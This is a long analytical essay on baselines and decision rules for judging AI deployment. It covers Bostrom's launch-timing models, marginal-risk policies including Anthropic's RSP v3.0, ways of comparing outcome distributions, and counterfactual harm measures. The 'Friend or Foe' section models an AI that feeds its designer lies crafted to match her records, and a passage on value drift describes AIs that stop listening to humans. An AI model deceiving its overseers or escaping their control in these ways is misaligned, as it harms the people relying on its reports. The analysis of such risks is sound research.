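Two people could agree on every number in this table and still disagree about whether releasing the AI was a mistake, because they might use different counterfactuals. Which counterfactual is relevant depends partly on who is deciding. Nobody can choose to keep the world as it is now. Governments might be able to delay AI by treaty, so they have reason to ask what a delay would bring. A single company can only release or withhold its own system, and rivals' systems will still arrive if it withholds its own.

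Marklund and colleagues use a baseline world that keeps changing, which rules out only the fixed present as a counterfactual. In their examples only humans change this world, but a designer could also put a later AI or a rival's AI into the matrix $P_\emptyset$. That would change the baseline value without any change to the AI she is judging.

### Deaths in the baseline

A world without advanced AI is still dangerous. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who will die without the operation. Other writers compare it to Russian roulette, which suggests that people who refuse to play will be fine.

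His simplest model considers only how long people now alive can expect to live. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would reduce everyone's annual risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it today has a probability $x$ of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when

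$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,$$

so any risk below about 97% is acceptable.

That limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%. The limit also depends on how much people care about distant years. Bostrom's later models include a discount rate, often 3% a year. At 3%, the remaining life of a person with a constant annual risk of death $m$ is worth $1/(m+0.03)$ discounted years, about 18 without superintelligence and 33 with it. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to about 44%.

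People also have different baselines. Under the model, with the same discount rate, someone who expects to live 10 more years could accept a risk of up to 76%, but someone who expects to live 60 more years could accept only 34%. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. He adds that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore tend to favour speed.

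### AI now or AI later

Most people who want to slow AI down don't want to give it up forever, so Bostrom also compares an immediate launch with a later one. Let $m_0 = 1/40$ be the annual risk of death before launch and $m_1 = 1/1400$ the risk after a successful one. The chance that a launch kills everyone starts at $p_0$ and shrinks at a continuous rate $r$ as safety research advances. Without discounting, the launch date that maximises expected years of life is

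$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

or immediately, if the expression in brackets is 1 or less. These are some of the delays that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives:

| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
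| 10% | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If research makes no progress, people die during the wait and the risk doesn't fall. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough. The best delay is longest when progress is between these extremes. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, the best delay is 2.6 years, by which time the risk is about 3.4%.

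The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. It uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, but 170,000 deaths a day is less than 0.8% of the world's population a year. Most people alive today are not close to death, so the deaths come later than a constant risk implies. With the actual death rate, the same formula gives a delay of a little over four years instead of 2.6.

Bostrom's more elaborate models separate the time before AI systems reach the necessary level from any pause after that. He expects safety research to go fastest in the weeks and months after such a system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use its help. In many versions of the model, the best course is therefore to reach that level quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

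Changes in the rest of the world can alter this advice. If people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years without advanced AI, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most people alive today would still be alive then. If nearly finished AI systems made wars or engineered pandemics more likely, waiting would become more dangerous.

Delaying AI may also change more than the date it arrives. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Research might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, and enforcing a ban might require a repressive global authority. Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, making later progress sudden and harder to control. He therefore doesn't derive any particular policy from the models. This caution is justified, and anyone who uses "the same AI, ten years later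 and safer" as a baseline also needs to explain how the world would get there.

### Whose losses count

Bostrom's calculation leaves out everyone not yet born. If superintelligence killed all humans, the model would count only the years lost by people now alive. He says that this is only one perspective. In earlier work he often took the opposite one, and in a 2003 paper he showed that very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction.

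In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that even people now alive want things the calculation ignores, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and perhaps a world they understand. He argued that in the surgery comparison, a social planner decides when to operate without asking the patient. Bostrom replied that a patient can use an analysis of the risks and still make the final decision. He also said he wouldn't endorse the paper's perspective on its own, but it might be one part of a more plausible view.

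Another participant argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments place little weight on people who might exist thousands of years from now. The critic agreed that governments care less about future people, but said this was very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone now alive dies happy. The critic thought almost any politician would call worldwide infertility a catastrophe.

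People disagree about how strong such concern is. Someone else in the discussion pointed to falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the simplest way, didn't find human extinction uniquely bad. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) also bases his case for faster AI development largely on benefits to billions of people alive today.

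Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He thinks most people would find it bizarre to be asked what risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and would reject even 1%. He wants a solid majority to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, though he doesn't require every person on Earth to agree.

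Bostrom is right that people who refuse the operation will still die, and any fair comparison has to include those deaths. But while a patient who chooses surgery risks only her own life, someone who launches a superintelligence risks the lives of people who would have refused and the existence of people who can't be asked.

### Extinction with and without AI

Even someone who cares only about the survival of humanity can't treat the baseline as safe, because humanity could also die out from other causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without advanced AI the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year. An AI carries a 5% risk at launch, but if humanity survives the launch, the AI's help cuts the risk to 0.01% a year. The chances of surviving $T$ years are

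$$0.999^T \ \text{without the AI}, \qquad 0.95\times 0.9999^T \ \text{with it}.$$

After 10 years, the chance of survival is 94.9% with the AI and 99.0% without it, so the AI looks like a serious mistake. After 100 years, the chance is 94.1% with it and 90.5% without it. The two chances are equal after about 57 years.

That date depends heavily on the annual risk without AI, which nobody knows well. If that risk were 0.2%, the chance of survival with the AI would catch up after about 27 years, and if it were 0.05%, after about 128 years. The date also depends on whether people compare the chance that humanity is still alive at a given time or the number of years it can expect to survive up to then. In the original example, the expected number of years is higher without the AI until about year 115, because it takes that long to make up for the expected years lost in the early decades.

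Launching an AI may be a mistake even if it makes the world better than it would be without advanced AI, because people might have done better by waiting. Suppose safety research cuts the launch risk by a tenth each year. The best delay is then about 17 years, which lowers the risk to about 0.8%.

| | Survival after 10 years | After 57 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 99.0% | 94.5% | 90.5% |
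| AI now | 94.9% | 94.5% | 94.1% |
| AI after 17 years | 99.0% | 97.1% | 96.7% |

Over a century, launching now is 3.6 percentage points better than never launching but 2.6 points worse than waiting. A developer who compares launching now only with never launching leaves out waiting, the better option.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) studies the same trade-off. Bostrom summarises its launch rule as waiting until the proportional improvement in safety no longer exceeds the background risk. In the example, that means waiting as long as another year of research raises the chance of a safe launch by more than the year's other dangers lower it. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worried that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks, so better safety techniques might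 not always make humanity safer.

### Values that would have changed anyway

Humanity might survive without AI and still end up with values that people today would dislike. This possibility came up in a discussion of *Saying the quiet part out loud* (2023), a LessWrong post by the user disturbance. The post considers accepting some extinction risk so that AI arrives in time to save its author and their loved ones from death. One commenter replied that most decent people would die to prevent their civilisation's extinction, since every future generation is at stake.

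Matthew Barnett questioned that reply in the comments. He argued that estimates of more than $10^{50}$ future lives at stake usually assume that somebody will permanently fix the values that guide the future, and that people or AIs with those values will then settle the reachable universe. If nobody does this, values will keep changing as they always have, and solving alignment today would only delay the time when something with values unlike ours settles the stars.

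A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a future guided by present human values is worth 100 and one guided by alien values is worth 10. If people fail at alignment, they get 10. If they succeed, there is a probability $\ell$ that human values last. Ignoring the period before the values change, alignment is worth

$$\big[100\,\ell + 10\,(1-\ell)\big] - 10 = 90\,\ell.$$

Alignment is worth 90 points if human values are certain to last, but only 9 if they have a one-in-ten chance of lasting. Barnett concludes that, at the lower value, the benefits of alignment become more comparable to those of achievements such as curing ageing for people now alive. A long delay would be harder to justify because billions of people might die during it.

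Ben Pace, in the comments on *Saying the quiet part out loud*, compared this to telling a ten-year-old about to be hit by a car that her life isn't at stake, since she will be a different person in 20 years. Barnett answered that a better comparison would be a 90-year-old, who will probably die within a few years anyway. Pace also denied that gradual cultural change is equivalent to an AI wiping out humanity. Barnett replied that he also had in mind how species replace one another over long periods, and that the future could hold further upheavals as drastic as a takeover by misaligned AI.

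Another commenter said that Barnett had only added a second problem to solve. The formula supports this. If people could raise $\ell$ from 0.1 to 0.9, alignment would be worth 81 points instead of 9, so anyone who hopes to stop value drift has more reason to work on alignment too. Barnett doubted there was a good way to stop it, because a strict global regime that prevented all cultural, biological and artificial evolution might be worse than the drift.

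Someone else doubted that human values would keep drifting once AIs held real power, because the AIs could step in whenever those values moved too far. Barnett thought variation and selection would continue among whatever beings existed, including AIs. AI might even speed the process up. *My modal tale of AI doom looks something like the following* describes a future in which developers align AIs almost perfectly, but the AIs' values drift until the AIs stop listening to humans, perhaps within decades.

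That last possibility weakens the claim that values "would have drifted anyway". If human values take 10,000 years to become unrecognisable without AI and 50 years with it, people lose 9,950 years of a world they would have valued. Drift lowers the value of the baseline, but an AI that speeds up the drift may still do great harm.

### Marginal risk

A company deciding about one product usually can't choose a world without advanced AI, or even one with AI ten years later. If it withholds its system, its customers can turn to competitors, so it may prefer to count only marginal risk. If $R(S)$ is the chance of a catastrophe when the set of systems $S$ is available, the marginal risk of system $i$ is

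$$R(S) - R(S \text{ without } i).$$

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, moved towards this way of thinking in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The company had said it might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

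Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the unilateral commitment. Anthropic argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this situation hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

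The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own, but it promises to follow them when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's regular Risk Reports will assess overall risk as well as marginal risk, which gives the company a way to say that the industry as a whole has become too dangerous.

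People disagree about how large the change was. The Anthropic employee who led work on the new policy wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always kept the right to revise its commitments if others didn't match them. The employee accepted that readers had easily come to think Anthropic had promised to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the post said it would be strange if a promise to delay had silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying".

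Some of Anthropic's comparisons use a world without recent AI instead of the current market. In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses one danger threshold for new chemical and biological weapons if a well-funded team could use it for work that would "otherwise" require one of a small number of leading specialists. According to a footnote, "otherwise" refers to a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Under that comparison, a rival's release in 2026 doesn't make Anthropic's own model count as any less dangerous.

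The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also compares models with one another, but to decide when a company can skip certain safety requirements. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* explains that the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. These companies normally need independent outside experts to evaluate a model. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article, a company can skip this step if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code. To show this, it has to compare benchmark results and features such as the models' architecture, and it usually has enough information to do so only for its own models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a similar exemption from publishing summaries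 of safety documents.

These exemptions save a company from repeating work on a model similar to one it has already examined. The comparison model must itself comply with the code, so a company cannot use the exemptions to justify releasing a dangerous model because a competitor has one.

### When every developer passes

Each developer's marginal risk can be low while the total risk is high. Suppose two companies sell models that can help terrorists build a weapon, and the chance of an attack is 5% if at least one model is available and zero if neither is. Withdrawing only one model leaves the risk at 5%, so each company's marginal risk is zero, although together they are responsible for the full 5%.

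The order of release matters too. The first company to release such a model adds 5 points of risk and fails the test, while the second adds nothing and passes. Once the second model is out, the first company can also pass by pointing to it. A company that expects a rival to release next month can argue that releasing now adds only a month of danger. If both companies argue this way, each can use the other's plans to justify its own.

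Risk can also build up in small steps. If a test allows each release to add half a percentage point of risk, and 20 releases carry independent risks of that size, the total risk is about 9.5%. Comparing each release with the market just before it never shows more than half a point, while a fixed baseline, such as the world with only the AI models of 2023, would show the whole increase.

Developers can reply that the objection applies to the whole industry, but each of them controls only its own system. In the example of the two terrorist-friendly models, a company that withdraws its model loses its customers and prevents no attacks. Withdrawing may also do harm if that company was the more careful of the two and was spending its income on safety research. On this view, asking one company to ignore its rivals' existence wouldn't make the world safer, and only governments or an agreement among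 developers could remove the 5%.

The reply is strongest when rivals already offer equally dangerous systems and won't change their plans. But a company can't assume that its choices won't affect its competitors. Pausing might persuade them or their governments to slow down, and releasing a system might make them hurry. Every developer can also believe that it is more careful than its rivals and that its withdrawal would make matters worse.

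A leading developer can sometimes change more than the marginal test suggests. Bostrom thinks one of the more attractive kinds of pause is one in which a leading company uses up its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. He notes that current leads are only a few months. If he is also right that safety research will go fastest in the first weeks and months after a powerful system exists, those few months could matter much more than their length suggests.

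## How two distributions of outcomes are compared

People who agree on what the world would have been like without an AI can still disagree about whether the AI improves on it, because there are several reasonable ways to judge which of two distributions of outcomes is better.

### Four rules

Let $v_{\text{AI}}$ be the value of the world with the AI and $v_{\text{ref}}$ the value of the reference world. Four rules are the obvious candidates:

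| Rule | The AI passes if |
|---|---|
| Expected value | $\mathbb{E}[v_{\text{AI}}] \geq \mathbb{E}[v_{\text{ref}}]$ |
| Catastrophe | $P(v_{\text{AI}} \leq c) \leq P(v_{\text{ref}} \leq c)$, where $c$ is the level that counts as a catastrophe |
| Stochastic dominance | $P(v_{\text{AI}} > x) \geq P(v_{\text{ref}} > x)$ for every level $x$, with a strictly higher chance for at least one |
| No one worse off | Every person affected does at least as well as she would have done in the reference world |

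An AI that dominates its baseline also passes the expected-value rule, and it passes the catastrophe rule for any value of $c$. Two people who rank all outcomes in the same order will agree that a dominating AI has a higher expected value than its baseline, even if one of them scores the best futures far higher than the other does.

The catastrophe rule is too weak to use alone. An AI certain to leave the world just above $c$ would pass, however good the world would have been without the AI.

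### One AI and two baselines

Suppose an AI produces a world worth 150 with probability 0.98 and a ruined world worth 0 with probability 0.02. One possible baseline is a world certain to be worth 100. Another is a world worth 100 with probability 0.97 and 0 with probability 0.03.

| | With the AI | Certain baseline | Risky baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 147 | 100 | 97 |
| Chance of ruin | 2% | 0% | 3% |
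| Chance of more than 50 | 98% | 100% | 97% |
| Chance of more than 120 | 98% | 0% | 0% |

The AI has a much higher expected value than the certain 100, but it fails the catastrophe and dominance rules because it introduces a danger that the certain baseline doesn't have. It passes all three rules when compared with the risky baseline.

Writing the baseline as a single number makes dominance almost impossible, because even a one-in-a-million chance of ruin prevents an AI from dominating a guaranteed outcome of 100. Exaggerating the dangers of a world without AI makes dominance too easy. A longer time horizon also raises the baseline's risk.

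We can't tell from these figures whether the AI makes anyone worse off, because that requires comparing the two worlds case by case. Suppose everyone shares the same fate. The table is consistent with the AI bringing ruin only in cases where ruin would have come anyway, which would make no one worse off. It is also consistent with the two dangers being independent, which would mean a 1.94% chance ($0.02 \times 0.97$) that the AI ruins a world that would have been fine.

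The rule also means different things depending on whether it is applied before or after the outcomes are known. Suppose 1,000 people would each have had 100 for certain, and an AI instead gives each of them an independent 98% chance of 150 and a 2% chance of 0. Beforehand, everyone's expected value rises to 147. Afterwards, about 20 people will have nothing. The total will almost certainly be close to 147,000, compared with 100,000 without the AI, so anyone who compares only totals will judge the result a great success.

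A rule that no one may end up worse off would protect those 20 people, but it would also block almost every large improvement, since curing a disease puts somebody out of work. A weaker rule would protect only particular groups. LaCroix observes that the communities most affected by predictive policing have the least ability to correct the system, and an average over the whole city could easily hide their losses.

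### Measuring a failure of dominance

Dominance often gives no verdict. If one distribution has better good outcomes and the other has better bad ones, neither dominates. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how far it fails. Their measure uses quantiles. The quantile $Q(q)$ is the level that the outcome stays at or below with probability $q$, so small values of $q$ describe the worst outcomes. Applied to values, it gives a gain and a shortfall:

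$$\text{gain} = \int_0^1 \big(Q_{\text{AI}}(q)-Q_{\text{ref}}(q)\big)_+\,dq, \qquad \text{shortfall} = \int_0^1 \big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\text{AI}}(q)\big)_+\,dq.$$

As in Kosoy's formula, negative differences count as zero. Compared with the certain 100, the AI in the example is 50 points better over 98% of the range and 100 points worse over the remaining 2%, so its gain is 49 and its shortfall is 2. The gain minus the shortfall is 47, which is also the difference in expected value. Compared with the risky baseline, the gain is 50 and the shortfall is zero.

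Chittepu and colleagues used this measure to train a small language model to give fewer harmful answers. They compared the whole distribution of harmfulness with that of a reference policy, the same model before this stage of training, whereas an existing method, Safe RLHF, limits the average harmfulness. But their training condition requires a minimum gain and doesn't limit the shortfall, so an AI with a gain of 49 and a shortfall of 2 could meet such a condition without dominating the reference policy. They acknowledge that the measure doesn't certify dominance, and report that the shortfall typically shrinks towards zero during training.

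A comparison can also give more weight to the worst outcomes. One such weighting gives conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. The AI in the example averages 90 over its worst 5% of outcomes, which is less than the certain 100, so it fails. It averages 120 over its worst 10%, so it passes. The result changes at 6%, and there is no mathematical reason to choose 5% over 10%.

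In the experiments, 55% of the reference model's answers were safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, 92% for the version that weighted all quantiles equally, and 97% for the CVaR version. However, the CVaR version's average harmfulness was higher than Safe RLHF's, and the model that judged safety had also guided the training. On a separate set of adversarial requests with an independent judge, the CVaR version beat Safe RLHF in 29% of comparisons and lost in 25%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. These results are modest evidence that comparing distributions helps, and most of that evidence comes from versions that emphasise bad outcomes.

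### When a 30% chance of ruin counts as beneficial

A definition that uses only expected value can classify very dangerous systems as beneficial. Suppose the baseline value is 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, as in the grid of Marklund and colleagues, but an agent can score more than the grid allows. An AI that scores 12 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise has an average of 8.4. It therefore counts as beneficial and isn't $\eta$-catastrophic for any $\eta$, although it has a 30% chance of undoing everything people have achieved. It would still count as beneficial with any risk below 35%, or below 90% if success were worth 78 instead of 12.

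The baseline value of 7.8 is also an average. The world without the AI might yield 7.8 for certain, or it might have a 65% chance of yielding 12 and a 35% chance of yielding 0. In the second case, the AI dominates its baseline, and refusing to deploy it would be more dangerous than deploying it. Marklund and colleagues define the probabilities needed to distinguish these cases, but their test uses only the averages.

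The argument for judging by expected value is that it matches the choice a designer faces. She has to choose between the whole gamble and the world without her AI, because she can't pick out in advance the 70% of cases in which it succeeds.

The defence also depends on what the scores mean. Marklund and colleagues assume that the designer's reward function represents her preferences between gambles as well as between outcomes. Under that assumption, scoring success at 12 means that she would give up a guaranteed 7.8 for any chance of success above 65%. If she finds the gamble unacceptable, 12 is the wrong score. For example, if she would accept at most a 5% risk of ruin, success is worth only about 8.2 to her. The AI then averages 5.7, which is below 7.8, so it fails.

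This answer is convincing if people choose their scores by thinking about gambles, but much less so if the scores come from adding up money, lives or user ratings, as they often do in practice. Someone who adds up lives has not said whether she would stake all of them on a 70% chance. Averages are also easier to defend for a company that takes thousands of small, independent risks, where gains and losses tend to balance, than for a civilisation that could lose everything and have no way to make up the loss later.

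A designer who doesn't trust her scores could keep the expected-value rule and add the catastrophe rule. The AI would then have to score above 7.8 on average without raising the chance of catastrophe above what it would have been anyway.

### Harm to individuals

Richens and colleagues compare two drugs that both raise survival from 50% to 80%. The first kills nobody, while the second kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have recovered untreated. Expected value, the chance of death and dominance depend only on the survival figures, so the drugs are equal by all three rules.

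Their measure of harm does separate the drugs. In simplified notation, the harm to a person from action $a$ with outcome $y$, compared with a default action $\bar a$, is

$$h(a,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(y^*)-U(y)\},$$

where $y^*$ is an outcome she might have had instead and $U$ is how much she values each outcome. Expected harm is the average of this over everything that might happen. For the drugs, it is the chance that a patient dies after treatment but would have lived without it.

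Survival rates alone give only a range for a drug's expected harm. If a fifth of treated patients die, and anywhere from none to all of them might have recovered untreated, the expected harm is between 0 and 20%.

To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract $\lambda$ times the harm from its objective. Suppose the second drug is improved to cure 85% of patients and kill 15%. It then saves 5 more patients in every 100 than the first drug, but 7.5 of the 15 it kills would have lived without treatment. A doctor with this objective prefers the second drug only if $\lambda$ is below two-thirds.

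Penalizing harm differs from being averse to risk. In another example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever the outcome, or cancel the investment and return her $80. Under all four rules, the trade is better than leaving the investment alone.

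An agent that maximises the average return multiplies the investment by 20, so a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2,000. An agent that penalises variance never makes the clever trade. With a variance penalty of 0.005, for example, the trade scores $110 - 50 = 60$ and cancelling scores 80. The agent cancels because the penalty applies to ordinary market movements that Alice had already accepted.

An agent that penalises harm ignores those movements and counts only the losses it adds. It never lowers Alice's expected return, but it isn't necessarily cautious. Multiplying the investment by 20 adds $1,900 to the expected return and about $158 of expected harm, so the agent makes the larger investment unless $\lambda$ is above about 12.

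Richens and colleagues also applied the method to trial data on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. A dose slightly below the one with the greatest average effect reduced expected harm by 90% and the average effect by only 2%. Comparing average effects alone would have favored the higher dose.

Their main theorem covers objectives that depend only on what happens, not on what would have happened otherwise. For any such objective, they prove that some change in the environment would lead the agent to choose a needlessly harmful action, even if it is retrained after the change. An action is needlessly harmful if another action would do less harm and have at least as high an expected utility. The theorem needs only mild assumptions about what the user values, but it doesn't show that the change is likely. The harm-penalised objective avoids the problem but requires a causal model, which is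 realistic to build for one drug but very ambitious for a society.

### Harms that would have happened anyway

The best-known objection to counterfactual accounts is that they can excuse obvious wrongs. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice hadn't. A simple comparison implies that Alice didn't harm Bob, because he would have lost his clubs anyway. A developer uses the same defence when it argues that a terrorist could have got the same help from a rival's model.

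Richens and colleagues reply by holding Eve's behaviour fixed at what she actually did. Eve stole nothing, so without Alice's theft Bob would still have his clubs. They call this a path-specific measure because it leaves out the effect Alice's action had through Eve's behaviour.

Holding other people's behaviour fixed sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots him to spare him. If Eve's behaviour is held fixed as it actually happened, Bob would have lived without the shot, so the shot counts as harm. Richens and colleagues therefore use the total comparison, which includes what Eve would have done, and conclude that the shot did Bob no harm. Yet they hold Eve's behaviour fixed when Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. They point out that the two cases have the same causal structure.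 The formula therefore doesn't determine which measure to use, and whoever applies it has to decide which kind of harm matters.

Richens and colleagues' criticism of the rival definition by Beckers and colleagues runs into the same difficulty. An officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. Richens and colleagues object that the rival definition blames the officer, because it lets people imagine the rescue while assuming that the second sharpshooter still doesn't fire. But holding Eve fixed relies on the same kind of assumption, and this method would also blame the officer if Richens and colleagues used it here.

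Both measures are informative in the case of the developer with a dangerous rival. If the rival's behaviour is held fixed, the developer's model made the attack possible, which may matter most to a court deciding who is responsible. In the total comparison, the model made no difference, which a government needs to know when deciding whether to ban that one model.

Critics also object that failing to help someone shouldn't count as harm. Bob would be happier if Alice gave him a set of golf clubs, but she doesn't harm him by keeping her money. Richens and colleagues answer that not giving him clubs is the natural default for Alice. If she worked in a shop and Bob had already paid for the clubs, the default would be to hand them over, and refusing would harm him. This seems right, but the default now depends on what Alice owes Bob, so anyone calculating the harm has to settle that first. Likewise,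 whether an AI harms someone by failing to warn them depends on whether it owed them a warning.

### Limits on risk first, averages second

*Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) treats alignment as a property of the outcomes a policy is likely to produce, not of a model's goals or reasoning. The proposed method simulates each policy many times to estimate its chance of breaking a stated constraint and its average loss in the worst cases. An institution sets a maximum for each, and the method selects the policy with the highest expected utility among those within both limits. If no policy qualifies, the system refers the decision to a human or does nothing.

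These limits are fixed numbers that don't depend on a reference world. The AI with a 2% chance of ruin would fail a 1% limit even if the baseline's chance were 3%, and it would pass a 5% limit even if the baseline had no risk of ruin. An institution could instead set the limits at the baseline's levels, which would combine the catastrophe rule with a comparison of averages.

Duffey illustrates the method with a simulation of 20 steps. The world starts normal and has a 2% chance at each step of turning bad permanently. A bold policy earns 1.2 per normal step and a cautious one earns 1.0. Both lose 2 per bad step, and the bold policy loses another 10 when the world turns bad. A run breaks the constraint if its total is −40 or lower.

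| | Bold policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 8.75 | 8.87 |
| Chance of breaking the constraint | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of runs | 47.4 | 37.6 |

The bold policy breaks the constraint if conditions turn bad in any of the first four steps, and the cautious policy breaks it only if they turn bad in the first. Neither dominates the other, because the bold policy earns more in the two-thirds of runs without trouble, 24 compared with 20.

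The cautious policy also has the higher expected utility, so an institution that compared only averages would have chosen it too. Duffey says that risk limits reverse the choice in a second setting, where an agent can act, ask a human or stop, but gives no figures for it. The simulation would produce a reversal if the bold policy earned 1.3 per normal step, because its expected utility would rise to about 10.4 while its chance of breaking the constraint would stay at about 7.8%.

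*Admissibility Alignment* argues for a definition under which an evaluation is incomplete unless it covers the whole distribution of outcomes. It contains no theorem, and its simulation shows only that two policies with similar averages can carry very different risks. Duffey acknowledges that the results depend on the scenarios people put into the simulation and that institutions choose the limits. For example, the bold policy would pass with a limit of 8% but not with a limit of 7%.

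### An AI that may be friend or enemy

Estimating a distribution is harder if nobody knows whether the AI is trying to help. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, compare only the best and worst cases. For example, a designer decides which patients should receive a risky treatment. She scores 1 for each patient treated correctly, −1 for each treated unnecessarily, and 0 for each left untreated. She knows that 40% of patients need the treatment but not which ones. Without the AI, she would treat nobody and score 0.

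She can give an AI another fact about each patient, one that divides the population into groups of 40% and 60%, and ask how that fact relates to the need for treatment. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and the AI reports this. She then treats that group and scores 0.4 per patient.

In the worst case, the smaller group again contains exactly the patients who need treatment, but the AI reports that none of them do and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches her records. She treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and scores −0.6.

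A designer could limit the damage by giving the AI less information, such as a fact that singles out only a tenth of patients. The AI could then mislead her about that tenth, but it couldn't persuade her to treat everyone else, because at most 40 of the remaining 90 in every 100 patients could need treatment. The best case would be 0.1 and the worst −0.1. If she weights the best case at 0.55 and the worst at 0.45, limited access scores 0.01, compared with −0.05 for full access and 0 for acting alone.

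Fudenberg and Liang prove a general version of this result for their model. When fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of patients in every group need treatment, each gain in the best case lowers the worst case by a fixed proportion of that gain, and a designer can choose any point along this trade-off by letting the AI influence only a small part of the population. When the share is closer to half, a hostile AI has more ways to lie, and each further gain in the best case lowers the worst case by more as the designer reveals more.

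The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the AI is either a perfect helper or a perfect enemy, that it knows the truth in both cases, and that the designer can check its report against reliable records. Marklund and colleagues' objection to worst-case yardsticks also applies here, since a careless AI would rarely find the most damaging lie that fits the records.

In the 40% example, any use of the AI also makes the worst case worse than acting alone. A designer who required the worst case to match that baseline would therefore never consult the AI about those patients, however likely it was to be a friend. Fudenberg and Liang avoid this by letting the designer choose how much weight to give the worst case, but their theorem doesn't specify that weight.

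## Baselines that have been measured: driving and biology trials

Comparing an AI's outcomes with a reference distribution requires knowing that distribution, and nobody knows it for most of the reference worlds people have proposed. Driving is an exception, because people drive enormous distances every year and the police record many of their crashes. A smaller example comes from a biology trial in which some novices had AI systems to help them in a laboratory and others had only the internet.

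### Two tests in British law

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the British government to write safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for road safety to be better with these vehicles "than it would otherwise be". The government can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved the principles. It published a draft in June 2026, and its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for further regulations.

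The first test compares the vehicle with a good driver, who serves as the baseline much as a base policy does. The second compares the country with how it would be without such vehicles. A vehicle can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average drivers have 4 crashes per million miles and careful drivers have 2. A self-driving car with 3 makes the roads safer if it replaces average drivers, but it is less safe than a careful driver.

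Self-driving cars can crash less often per mile than human drivers and still increase the total number of crashes. Suppose people drive 100 million miles a year and have 4 crashes per million miles, or 400 in total. Self-driving cars, with 2 crashes per million miles, then take over 20 million of those miles, and cheap self-driving rides add another 30 million that nobody would otherwise have driven. Human drivers now have 320 crashes and self-driving cars have 100, so the total rises to 420. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) warn in *Rise of the machines* that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit of safer driving.

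The second baseline is also moving. Britain aims to cut deaths and serious injuries on its roads by 65% by 2035, compared with 2022–2024, according to *Automated Vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's consultation on the draft principles. If Britain met this target without self-driving cars, adding self-driving cars with half of today's rate of serious injury would make its roads more dangerous in 2035.

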